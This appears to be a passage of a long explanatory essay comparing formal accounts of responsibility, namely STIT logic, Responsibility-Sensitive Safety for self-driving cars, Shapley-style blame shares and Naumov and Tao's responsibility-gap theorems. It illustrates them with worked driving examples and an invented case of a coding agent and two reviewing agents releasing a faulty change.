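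Logics of "seeing to it that", or STIT, can express this complaint because they cover both bringing something about and failing to prevent it. In the simplest version, an agent sees to an outcome if its choice guarantees the outcome and the outcome was not inevitable, much like active responsibility. When agents move in turn, the guarantee could come from an agent's whole strategy or from one decisive move. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) rejects both options. Others may be unable to observe a strategy, and judging someone by it can mean punishing a plan never carried out. Judging only the decisive move can give too much credit. A doctor who neglects a patient in danger for six days and cures him on the seventh makes the decisive move, but the patient could have died at any time before then.

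Shi combines the two ideas. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could have guaranteed the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last alternative. Factory 2 meets these conditions. It could have ensured that some fish died whatever factory 1 chose, by picking C if factory 1 picked A, or B if factory 1 picked B. When it picked C, it removed the last chance of saving all the fish.

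Shi's example is a clemency procedure in Montana. A board either denies a prisoner's petition or recommends it to the governor, who can grant clemency only with that recommendation.

| What happened | Who could have prevented it | Who saw to it |
|---|---|---|
| The board denied the petition and the prisoner stayed in prison | Nobody | The board |
| The board recommended clemency, but the governor refused | The governor | The governor |
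| The governor granted clemency and the prisoner went free | The board and the governor | Nobody |

Shi proves that, in game trees, neither kind of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other. The definitions also apply to responsibility itself. The governor refused clemency, but the board could have prevented him from being responsible by denying the petition first, so the board is responsible for his responsibility. Shi suggests that this second level matters when the agent that acted is not a suitable target for blame, as with a young child and its guardians or an autonomous agent and its designers.

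### Power without fault

An agent can have the power to prevent a harm without being at fault for it. In Halpern's hospital example, any of the hundred doctors could have guaranteed the patient's treatment. Under all three of Baier and colleagues' definitions, each doctor therefore has a 1/100 share of the responsibility, including the one who was assigned to the patient and forgot.

Frankfurt's case raises the opposite problem. Jones seems to be at fault for poisoning Smith, but he could not have prevented the death alone, because Black was waiting in reserve. Only Jones and Black together could have prevented it, so they have equal shares of responsibility, although Black never did anything.

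Supporters reply that these definitions are not meant to measure fault. Baier and colleagues call their account descriptive and avoid the word "blameworthiness" because the account leaves out values and intentions. Parker and colleagues consider agentive responsibility necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. On this view, duty determines which of the agents with the power to prevent an outcome is at fault for it. Some versions of STIT logic include obligations for this purpose. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) compares readings of the principle that an agent can have a duty to do only what it is able to do.

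The reply works well for the doctors, since all of them could have treated the patient but only one had a duty to. It works less well for Jones, who had a duty not to poison Smith but could not have prevented his death. To cover Jones, the outcome would have to be described as death by poison, which he could have prevented alone. In both cases the verdict depends heavily on who had which duties, which a game tree does not show.

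## Responsibility as breach of a rule agreed in advance

People can assign duties by writing rules before anything goes wrong. An agent is then responsible for an outcome if it broke its rule. The most developed rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. They wanted to express tort law's "duty of care", the requirement to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, as equations that a computer can check.

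They argue that neither a promise of zero crashes nor road testing could serve this purpose. A car surrounded by other cars cannot stop all of them from hitting it. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take around 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the car's planning software would require repeating those miles.

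### Safe distance and proper response

In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane and neither reverses. The distance between them is safe if the rear car would not hit the front car even in the worst case that the rule allows. In that case, the front car brakes as hard as it is permitted to. The rear car keeps accelerating until its response time is over and then brakes only as hard as it has to. The minimum safe distance is

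d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest permitted acceleration during that time. The rear car must then brake at b_min or more, and the front car may brake at up to b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

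| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its original speed before braking | 10.0 |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra distance because it may be accelerating | 0.25 |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) | Distance it needs to stop from 21 m/s | 55.1 |
| − v_f² / (2 b_max) | Distance the front car covers while stopping | −25.0 |
| Total | Minimum safe distance | 40.4 |

If b_max is 6 instead of 8, the front car needs 33.3 m to stop and the safe distance falls to 32.0 m. A gap of 35 m is therefore dangerous when b_max is 8 but safe when it is 6. Cutting the response time to 0.3 s, with b_max still at 8, would also make that gap safe, because the safe distance would be 34.1 m.

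On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response depends on which of the two distances was the last to become unsafe:

- If one car has come too close behind another, it may do anything during the response time except accelerate beyond the limit. It must then brake at b_min or more until the distance is safe. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.
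- If the cars are side by side and have come too close sideways, each must stop moving towards the other once the response time is over.
- If they are driving towards each other in one lane, both must brake, and the car going the wrong way must brake harder.

A vehicle is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. Suppose a car pulls into a lane just ahead of another car, which hits it from behind. The lengthwise distance was already unsafe, and the situation became dangerous only when the sideways distance became unsafe too. The car changing lanes then had to stop its sideways movement, and it is responsible because it did not. Under a further rule, a driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so. If the car behind could have braked in time and did not, it is also responsible.

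This definition gives a yes or no for each vehicle. Unlike the causal scores, it does not test whether the breach made a difference to the crash. It also does not depend on what the vehicle believed. A car that fails to recognise a lorry in plain view still has to respond to it, because only a blocked line of sight counts as an excuse for not seeing something.

Similar rules cover junctions and pedestrians. A car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. For a pedestrian standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², which gives a safe distance of half a metre. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give about 15 m, but the same assumptions produce only 5.2 m. If a car enters a runner's path 10 m ahead and the runner fails to stop, the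 car is responsible under the 15 m distance, but the runner is responsible under the 5.2 m distance.

### Why compliance prevents collisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car always makes the proper response, there will be no collisions. The proof considers two cars at a time, starting at a safe distance from each other. They cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation. When they enter it, they are still just far enough apart for the proper response to prevent contact. Either the danger passes and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation, or the cars stop getting closer.

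Applying the rules to each pair of cars separately works only because the required responses never conflict. A car may have to brake or stop moving sideways in response to each neighbour, and it can meet all these requirements by following the strictest. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The theorem assumes that no front car brakes harder than b_max, that the hardware and software work without faults, and that each car knows the others' positions and speeds without delay. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, point out that the response time covers only the car's reaction once it has this information. They argue informally that cars using late information would crash. If the rear car used information that was 0.3 s old and took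 another 0.5 s to start braking, it would need 50.0 m, not 40.4 m. One could try counting the delay as part of the response time, but Roohi and colleagues say it is unclear how to repair the rule and that any repair would need its own proof. They also leave open whether every crash would have at least one responsible party when information arrives late.

### A crash with nobody clearly responsible

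A car's sensors cannot detect what the vehicle in front hides, even if they give perfect information about everything in view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a yellow car following a red car at a safe distance, with a blue car standing still further ahead, hidden from the yellow car. At the last moment, the red car swerves around the blue car. The yellow car hits the blue car because another car beside it leaves no room to swerve.

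The yellow car kept the required distance from the red car. It was also allowed to assume that the red car was responding properly to whatever was in front. If that had been true, the red car would have braked and the yellow car could have stopped behind it. The red car broke the rule by approaching the blue car too fast, but it was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the yellow car is not responsible and that it is unclear whether one can blame the red car.

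The authors do not require the yellow car to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden ahead, because they consider that too defensive. At 30 m/s, with braking of 10 m/s², a car travels 45 m while stopping, even if it reacts instantly, and drivers commonly follow much more closely than that on motorways.

The case is consistent with their theorem, since the red car broke a rule, but it shows that the car that broke the rule need not be one of the cars that collided. Read literally, their definition makes the red car responsible, because it requires only a failure to respond properly. They hesitate because of an extra condition, not written into the definition, that a responsible vehicle must have been involved in the crash.

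The paper also extends the theorem to roads where vehicles can be hidden from one another. The proof assumes that anything blocking the view between two road users is a third road user, which must respond properly to both. But the paper's first example of a blocked view is a building at a junction, which is not a road user and cannot respond. The paper lets drivers assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed, which might be enough to cover this case, but the proof does not include that argument.

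### Putting the rules into formal logic

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as a set of contracts. Each rule consists of a condition that a vehicle can check immediately, such as the safe distance, and a response that will keep it safe from then on if others act responsibly. In return, the vehicle must act responsibly so that others can rely on it. This makes the rules easier to verify, because one can prove that they prevent collisions without examining how any particular car works, and treat whether a real car follows them as a separate question. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses this separation to extend formal proofs to junctions.

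The original proofs were done on paper. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the rules for two cars in one lane, travelling in the same direction or towards each other. They proved that the distances the rules require are safe and minimal, meaning that if the cars start any closer, some behaviour the rules allow ends in a collision. They left sideways movement for later work because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping.

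Strauss and Mitsch also used the verified rules to derive a monitor that can identify when a breach occurs. In one simulation, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and the proper response then would have prevented the crash.

To examine what the rules commit a driver to, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated several of them into a logic of obligation based on "seeing to it that". Under one rule, right of way is given, not taken. They first wrote this as a duty to ensure that either one does not proceed or everybody else has given way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop, the logic then implies that it has a duty to make everybody else give way, which is unreasonable.

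Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace this with a duty not to proceed if right of way has not been granted. But "if it is not granted, do not proceed" is equivalent to "do not proceed, or have it granted". By the same derivation, the sliding car has a duty to ensure that it is granted right of way, so the problem remains. They also add a duty on the whole group to give way to somebody, since otherwise traffic would stop.

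Their main criticism is that RSS makes a car responsible only for collisions it is involved in. A driver who brakes repeatedly might cause the car behind to do the same, and a third car might then run into the second. RSS does not forbid the first driver from contributing to that crash. In their logic, failing to refrain from something when one could have is the same as doing it, so they conclude that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents between others.

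The formal argument is narrower than this example. In their logic, a car sees to an accident only if its action guarantees the accident, and repeated braking does not guarantee one if the third car keeps its distance. Under RSS, the third car would be responsible for not responding properly. The objection is still persuasive, because most people would also criticise the first driver. But a rule about crashes between other cars would have to cover more than two vehicles at a time, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limited RSS to pairs to keep the calculations and the proof manageable.

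### Parameters, exceptions and liability

The 35 m gap shows how much the choice of parameters matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make that choice and accept that the values could differ for robotic cars, human drivers and icy roads. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which adapts a vehicle's safety margins to its surroundings, argues that no single set of parameters suits all conditions. Changing the parameters during a drive could make a car safer, but it would also make it harder to determine who was responsible afterwards. An investigator would need to know which values applied at the moment of danger and whether there was good reason to use them.

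Under fixed limits, a driver can also be responsible for a crash after breaking a limit to help somebody. Suppose b_max is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child who runs into the road. If the car behind then hits the front car, the front car is responsible because it braked too hard. The rule about avoiding crashes does not excuse it, because that rule permits only manoeuvres within the normal braking limit. Regulators could raise b_max to 9 m/s², but every car in the earlier example would then have to leave 43.2 m instead of 40.4 m. With no limit, cars would have to leave 65.4 m, as though the vehicle in front were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject having no limit because traffic could not flow normally.

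Another worry is that a rule proposed by a manufacturer may mainly protect manufacturers. Hasuo presents this protection as a benefit. Manufacturers currently risk unexpected and excessive liability, which could deter them from selling automated cars, and RSS would define where their responsibility ends. Roohi and colleagues state as a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be responsible for an accident, but this follows directly from the definition of responsibility. They point out that no one would be blamed under a policy that prevented nothing, either.

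The protection is therefore only as reasonable as the rule. In its favour, RSS is supposed to ensure that every crash involves a breach by someone, and its precise conditions can be used to show either that a manufacturer's car complied or that it broke the rule. However, as the occlusion case shows, the driver who broke the rule may have already left the scene. A manufacturer could then be free of blame while the owner of the blue car has nobody obvious to hold responsible. Whether a court would accept compliance as a defence is a separate legal question.

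### Standards and use in 2025 and 2026

The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a related standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a developer's safety model must consider. These include the kind of assumption that b_max represents, but the standard does not require the RSS formula or any other particular model. According to the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*), the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

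The standard is still active. In April, IEEE (2025) added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on choosing assumptions for a scenario and finding suitable values. IEEE (2026) reported in May that it had published an amendment, IEEE 2846a, covering more scenarios and road users. The approved draft was on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. The working group's voting members were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, but not Mobileye. Membership shows that a company is interested in the standard but does not establish that its cars follow it.

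Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye used RSS as the basis for its own self-driving car. Recent research also uses RSS for purposes other than assigning responsibility:

- *ScenePilot* (2026) uses it to generate difficult test scenarios, but replaces its "intentionally conservative" distances with ones closer to the physical limits of braking.
- *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run outside the vehicle.
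- *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a classification of driving behaviours, treats RSS distances as one possible way to set safety thresholds.

### Learning the allocation from drivers

One could estimate who must do what from how people drive instead of writing it down. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts with a safety score that is zero or more as long as the cars are safe. A constraint limits how fast the score may fall as it approaches zero, and the cars must share the work of meeting this constraint.

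Suppose the score would fall too fast by 4 units if neither of two cars acted. Under equal sharing, each car would have to contribute 2 by braking or steering. Cosner and colleagues add an adjustment, γ, to each car's required contribution, and γ depends on the positions and speeds of all the cars. If γ is 1.5 for the rear car and −1.5 for the front car, the rear car must contribute 3.5 and the front car 0.5. The adjustments must add up to at least zero so that the total is always enough. Cosner and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe if each makes its required contribution.

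They estimate γ by looking for the smallest adjustments under which the drivers in a set of recordings did what was required of them. They acknowledge that the recordings cannot show whether a driver slowed down because safety required it or the driver wanted to, so the method needs further assumptions to separate the two.

The method can reflect customs that a fixed formula leaves out, such as how much drivers expect a merging car to do. But it treats the recorded drivers as experts, so if most of them follow too closely, the learned allocation may count that as responsible. The learned function is also harder to use as a rule agreed in advance, because a driver can't look it up as easily as a required distance.

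A different approach measures how much one road user restricts another. Ashwin George and colleagues proposed "feasible action-space reduction" for movement on a grid in 2023 and extended it to continuous movement in 2025. They compare the collision-free actions an agent has after another agent moves with those it would have had if the other agent had moved as norms prescribe. If a cyclist has ten safe options when a car stays in its lane but only four when the car cuts across, cutting across removes 60% of them.

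Unlike RSS, this gives a degree of causal responsibility even when nobody crashes. It could also detect a car that restricts others without breaking an RSS rule. However, the result depends on the prescribed move. If the car was supposed to cut across, then doing so counts as taking no options away from others, so someone still has to decide the prescribed move first.

### A rule for software agents

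A team of software agents has no braking distance, but it could use rules with the same structure. Each agent would need a condition that it can check before acting and a response that is safe if the other agents do their part. For the clinic's dose guide, the rules might be:

- The collecting agent attaches a source to every figure, or marks the figure as missing.
- The writing agent copies only figures that have a source.
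- The checking agent opens every source and blocks the guide if a figure does not match.

If all three agents comply and read the sources correctly, no invented dose reaches the nurse. After a failure, an investigator could look for the breach in the agents' records without estimating what any of them believed, which is hard to establish for a language model.

The occlusion problem would be common in such a team, because agents often receive results without seeing the work behind them. If the collecting agent attaches a false source, the writing agent may copy the figure without breaking its rule, much as the yellow car may rely on the red one. In a collision, the vehicles involved are obvious. An overdose has no equivalent test, so the rules would have to state whether an agent can be responsible for a harm several steps after its breach.

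Conditions are also harder to write for language than for distance. An agent can check whether a number matches its source, but whether a summary is misleading may be a matter of judgement. Even for driving, Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take enormous effort, because each scenario needs its own rule and proof. He suggests putting the existing rules into a safety architecture, in which a complex controller drives normally and a simpler one takes over to make the proper response when a safety condition is about to fail. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same design and treats the vehicle as a black box, so nobody needs to understand how the complex controller works internally.

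A clinic could similarly let a language model write the guide and have a simple program withhold it whenever a figure has no matching source. This would protect patients from invented figures, but not from a correct figure next to the wrong drug, unless another rule covered that. Without such a rule, an agent that made this mistake would have breached nothing, so under this definition it would not be responsible for the harm.

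## The five accounts applied to one case

An agent that breaks no rule can still have caused a harm, expected it or had the power to stop it. The following invented case is small enough to work through under all five kinds of definition. A coding agent submits a faulty change to a company's software. Two reviewing agents approve it. One approval is enough for release, so the change goes live.

Let C be 1 if the coder submits a faulty change, and let R₁ and R₂ be 1 if the first and second reviewers approve it. The outcome H is the release of a faulty change:

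H = C and (R₁ or R₂)

Before approving, each reviewer thought there was a 20% chance that the change was faulty and a 90% chance that the other reviewer would approve it, whether or not it was faulty. Rejecting a change is assumed to have no downside for the reviewer, and this assumption affects the results.

### Working out the scores

If the coder had not submitted the change, there would have been no faulty release, so the coder's degree of responsibility is 1. If only the first reviewer had rejected the change, the second reviewer's approval would still have been enough to release it. The release depends on the first reviewer only after one variable, R₂, is changed to 0, so the first reviewer's degree is 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to the second.

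A reviewer's degree of blame is the average of this score over what it thought possible when it approved:

| Situation | Probability | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, and the other reviewer approves | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1/2 |
| Faulty, and the other reviewer rejects | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 1 |
| Not faulty | 0.8 | 0 |

The average is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

Blameworthiness compares two probabilities. If the reviewer approves, the chance of a faulty release is 0.2. If it rejects, the chance is 0.18, because the other reviewer will probably approve. The difference is 0.02.

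Beckers's degree starts with the same 0.02 and adds a term, weighted by α, for causing the faulty release. A fault and one approval are together sufficient for a faulty release, but a fault alone is not, so approving a faulty change causes the release even if the other reviewer also approves. The change is faulty with probability 0.2, and rejecting it can never cause the release, so the total is 0.02 + 0.2α. If α is 1, the second term is ten times the first.

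The coder alone could have prevented the release, as could the two reviewers together, but neither reviewer could have done so alone. This holds even though nobody knew about the fault, because withholding or rejecting the change prevents the release whether or not the change is faulty.

For the Shapley shares, a coalition is worth 1 if it could have prevented the release and 0 otherwise. The three agents can join in six orders. The coder raises the value from 0 to 1 in the four orders where it joins first or second, so its share is 2/3. In the other two orders, the second reviewer to join raises the value to 1 by completing the pair of reviewers. Each reviewer does this in one order, so each has a share of 1/6.

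*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* instead bases responsibility on which coalitions' actions guaranteed the release, namely those containing the coder and at least one reviewer. The coder's share is again 2/3 and each reviewer's is 1/6. The shares are the same because a coalition guarantees the release exactly when the remaining agents cannot prevent it, so reversing every order of joining turns one calculation into the other.

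Friedenberg and Halpern would divide a smaller total. Given the first reviewer's beliefs, the chance of a faulty release was 0.2, and the three agents together could have reduced it to 0. If any coalition can coordinate at no cost, the coder alone could have removed all of that risk, and so could the two reviewers together. The first reviewer alone could have removed 0.02. The second reviewer alone could have removed none, because the first was going to approve. The shares are 0.13 for the coder, 0.04 for the first reviewer and 0.03 for the second.

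A rule-based definition can't yet assign responsibility in this case, because the description leaves out what each agent was supposed to do. Suppose the company requires the coder to test its change and each reviewer to run the changed code. The coder and the first reviewer comply and see no fault, but the second reviewer approves the change without running it. Only the second reviewer is then responsible, even though its approval made no difference.

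### Changing one feature at a time

The table adds two variations. In one, the company releases a change only if both reviewers approve it. In the other, one approval is still enough, but each reviewer is certain that the other will approve. Cells with three numbers list the values for the coder, the first reviewer and the second reviewer, in that order.

| Measure | Original case | Release needs both approvals | Reviewers certain of each other's approval |
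|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| A reviewer's degree of blame | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| A reviewer's blameworthiness | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Beckers's degree for a reviewer | 0.02 + 0.2α | 0.18 + 0.18α | 0.2α |
| Shapley shares for what happened | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Shares of group blameworthiness, on the first reviewer's beliefs | 0.13, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.133, 0.033, 0.033 |
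| Who could have prevented the release | The coder, or both reviewers together | Any one of the three | The coder, or both reviewers together |
| Who broke a rule | Whoever skipped a required check | Whoever skipped a required check | Whoever skipped a required check |

If release needs both approvals, any one agent could have stopped it. Each of the three agents therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, and their Shapley shares are equal. A reviewer's blameworthiness rises from 0.02 to 0.18, even though its beliefs and actions are the same as before.

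A reviewer's expectation about its colleague also has opposite effects under the two release rules. Let p be the probability the reviewer assigns to its colleague approving. When one approval is enough for release, the reviewer's blameworthiness is 0.2 × (1 − p), which is close to zero if it expects its colleague to approve anything. When release needs both approvals, its blameworthiness is 0.2 × p, and the same expectation brings it close to the maximum of 0.2.

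In the last column, rejecting the change would not have made a faulty release less likely, so each reviewer's blameworthiness is 0. Beckers still counts each reviewer as responsible, because a reviewer who rejected the change would not have helped cause the release, even though it would have been just as likely. He notes that the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza reached the same conclusion about an agent who knows that an outcome will happen anyway and still chooses to cause it.

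His main argument for this verdict is weaker here than in the firing squad case, where a definition based only on the probability of the death left nobody responsible. Here the coder could still be blameworthy. If it also thought the change was 20% likely to be faulty and was certain that someone would approve it, its score would be 0.2. But the two reviewers, whose job was to catch the coder's mistakes, would score zero.

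Friedenberg and Halpern's method gives each of these two reviewers a share of 0.033, because together they could have stopped the release. Each share is a sixth of the 0.2 total, the same proportion as in the Shapley shares for what actually happened.

### Where the accounts part

The accounts differ on five questions: whether blame must add up to a fixed total, whether an agent's beliefs count, whether the burden of acting differently counts, whether greater ability raises blame, and whether anyone can be at fault without a norm.

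The degrees of responsibility add up to 2 in the original case and 3 when release needs both approvals. The Shapley shares add up to 1 in both, so the coder's share falls from 2/3 to 1/3 although its conduct is the same. Baier and colleagues intend their shares only for comparing players within one game, and note that Chockler and Halpern's degree is designed to be comparable across models. If the company added up a coder's shares over a year of incidents, the total would partly reflect which release rule applied each time. The degrees avoid that problem, but the company couldn't use them directly to divide a repair bill because they don't add up to 1.

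Beliefs do not affect the degree of responsibility or the Shapley shares for what happened, which would be the same even if both reviewers had known about the fault and wanted it released. The belief-based scores do change, but sometimes by less than one might expect. A reviewer that knows the change is faulty, and thinks its colleague is 90% likely to approve it, has a blameworthiness of only 0.10 for approving it. Its degree of blame is 0.55, and Beckers's degree is 0.1 + α. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately, so they could still criticise this reviewer for trying to get a faulty change released. That criticism would not apply if the reviewer didn't care whether the change was released, and in that case 0.10 seems too low.

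The scores also depend on how likely the other reviewer is to approve a *faulty* change. Suppose the other reviewer still approves 90% of changes overall but only 60% of faulty ones. The first reviewer's blameworthiness rises from 0.02 to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and its degree of blame rises from 0.11 to 0.14. An investigator who had only the overall approval rate would get both scores wrong.

If costs are ignored, a reviewer gets a positive score for approving a change whenever it thinks there is any chance of a fault and any chance that its colleague will reject the change. The only way to be sure of avoiding blame is then to reject everything, and the company would never release any software. If rejecting costs 4 units more than approving and N is 5, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula reduces the 0.02 to 0.004. Friedenberg and Halpern's shares also take costs into account, but Chockler and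 Halpern's scores and Beckers's do not.

Suppose that release needs both approvals, but a software bug makes the second reviewer's rejections fail half the time. Under Mu and Najib's definition, the coder and the first reviewer now have shares of 5/12 each, and the second reviewer has 1/6. The first reviewer has a larger share than the second because its rejection would certainly have worked. If the second reviewer knows about the bug, its blameworthiness also falls, from 0.18 to 0.09. Mu and Najib think it reasonable for responsibility to increase with capability, and for two reviewers with the same duties it often is. But if the second reviewer failed to report the bug when it was supposed to, it benefits from the rule, as the car with bad brakes did. A rule that required a report would count the failure to report as a breach.

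Every measure in the table except the last can be calculated without knowing what each agent was supposed to do, so these measures cannot directly distinguish a reviewer that ran the code from one that did not. Differences in the reviewers' beliefs may distinguish them indirectly. If running the code lowered the first reviewer's estimate of a fault to 5%, its blameworthiness would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but a reviewer that ran nothing and was just as confident would get the same score. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that their definition includes only the expected effect on the outcome and the cost of acting, whereas the law may also consider how far someone departed from a legal norm. A rule-based definition distinguishes the two reviewers directly, but only if someone wrote the rule beforehand.

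### Facts, words and values

Complete records would settle some disagreements about the case, such as how many approvals the release needed, whether a reviewer ran the code, and what probability the reviewer gave to a fault. What would have happened otherwise is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer.

One of these is why the second reviewer approved. Suppose it saw the first reviewer's decision and would have copied it either way. The first reviewer could then have prevented the release alone by rejecting the change. In Baier and colleagues' causal version, the first reviewer's share rises from 1/6 to 1/2, the coder's falls to 1/2, and the second reviewer's falls to 0. The records might contain only two approvals whether or not the second reviewer was copying, so an investigator might have to rerun the second reviewer with the first decision reversed.

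The causal definitions give different results for the copying reviewer, as they do for the gang whose members shoot because their leader does. The reviewer's approval is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and under Beckers's definition, but not under Halpern's modified definition. More evidence about the reviewers would not settle this, because the disagreement is over what should count as a cause.

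Many of the differences in the table arise because the accounts measure different things. In the original case, a reviewer has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley share of 1/6. Someone can accept both, since the first measures how close the reviewer was to being decisive and the second is its portion of a fixed total. They conflict only when people call both "responsibility" and expect them to match. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions do not capture every sense of "responsibility" and "blame", and Friedenberg and Halpern say that theirs matches "at best" one way in which people use "blame".

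The reviewer that is certain of its colleague's approval is a harder case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give it a score of 0 and Beckers holds it responsible, even though they can agree on every fact. Part of the disagreement is again about which agents the word "responsible" should pick out. The score of 0 is correct if the word covers only agents that knowingly made the harm more likely, and Beckers is right if it also covers agents that avoidably took part in causing the harm. Giving the two meanings different names would clarify the company's choice about whether to keep using this reviewer, but the company would still have to decide how much it minds a reviewer approving a change it thinks may be faulty because someone else will approve it anyway.

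## Whether some single agent is always responsible

When two reviewers approve a faulty change and each points out that the other would have approved it anyway, the company can still hold the coder responsible. In some group decisions, no single agent can be held responsible. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three agents who decide by majority vote, on paper ballots, whether to spare a cat's life. All three vote to kill it. No voter could have saved the cat by voting differently, because the other two votes were enough to kill it.

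In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao use the strategic definition, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the decision, it could have guaranteed a different one. The responsibility gap is the set of outcomes for which no agent is responsible. If the cat dies by two votes to one, either agent in the majority could have saved it by switching, so both pass the but-for test. But the agents voted without knowing each other's votes, so none of them could have guaranteed its survival, and none is responsible under the strategic definition.

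The opposite problem is diffusion of responsibility, in which more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, warn that it can create a "circle of blame", in which each party blames the others. The cat vote can produce both problems. Suppose the voters are Ann, Bob and Charles, and they vote openly in that order.

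| Ann | Bob | Charles | Responsible for the cat's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | Kill | Either | Nobody |
| Kill | Spare | Kill | Charles |
| Spare | Kill | Kill | Bob and Charles |

Once Ann has voted to kill the cat, Bob cannot guarantee its survival, because Charles might also vote to kill it. If Ann votes to spare the cat, Bob can save it by voting the same way, and if he doesn't, Charles still can.

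### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao studied which procedures for making a yes-or-no decision always leave someone responsible, whichever answer comes out. An agent is a dictator at some point in the procedure if, from there, it can guarantee a yes and can also guarantee a no. A procedure is an "elected dictatorship" if every course it can take passes through a point where some agent is a dictator. Different courses may have different dictators.

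In one example, a dean can either decide a matter himself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because he could have decided either way himself. The committee members are never responsible. A tie-breaking vote does not guarantee that someone is responsible. If two senators vote by paper ballot and the Vice President breaks ties, the Vice President is a dictator only after a tie, so nobody is responsible when the senators agree.

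Naumov and Tao prove that if every agent knows all the earlier moves, a procedure has no gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gap because the dictator could always have guaranteed the opposite of what happened. To prove the converse, suppose a gap-free procedure can finish without a dictator. Someone is responsible at the end, so at some point an agent could guarantee an outcome. Suppose that at the earliest such point the agent could guarantee a yes. It could not also guarantee a no, or it would be a dictator. The decision can then continue so that this agent keeps its power to guarantee a yes, never gains the power to guarantee a no, and the answer is yes. Nobody could have guaranteed a no before that point, because nobody could guarantee any outcome, and nobody else could have done so afterward, because two agents cannot have the power to guarantee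 opposite outcomes at the same time. So nobody is responsible for the yes, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure has no gap.

Naumov and Tao also prove that if agents move one at a time and know all the earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. They first shrink the game tree to the smallest one that preserves each agent's powers, for example by merging consecutive moves by the same agent. Suppose that in this tree one agent can either choose yes, which ends the procedure, or pass the decision to another agent, who can choose yes or no. If the second agent chooses no, both agents could have prevented that outcome, so a tree without diffusion can't contain this pattern. By similar arguments, whoever moves last must be able to choose any outcome, which makes that agent a dictator.

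With two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. In effect, they compete to be the first to reach a point where they can dictate, and in a finite game of this kind one player always has a winning strategy. With three or more agents, there may be no dictator at the start.

An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion of responsibility. In Naumov and Tao's model of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can override a veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

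The theorem about gaps holds only for two outcomes. Suppose one agent strikes out one of three options and a second agent chooses between the remaining two. The second agent could always have prevented the result by choosing the other option, so there is no gap, even though neither agent can ever guarantee whichever of the three options it wants. There is diffusion, because the first agent could also have prevented the result by striking out the winning option.

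### What the agents know

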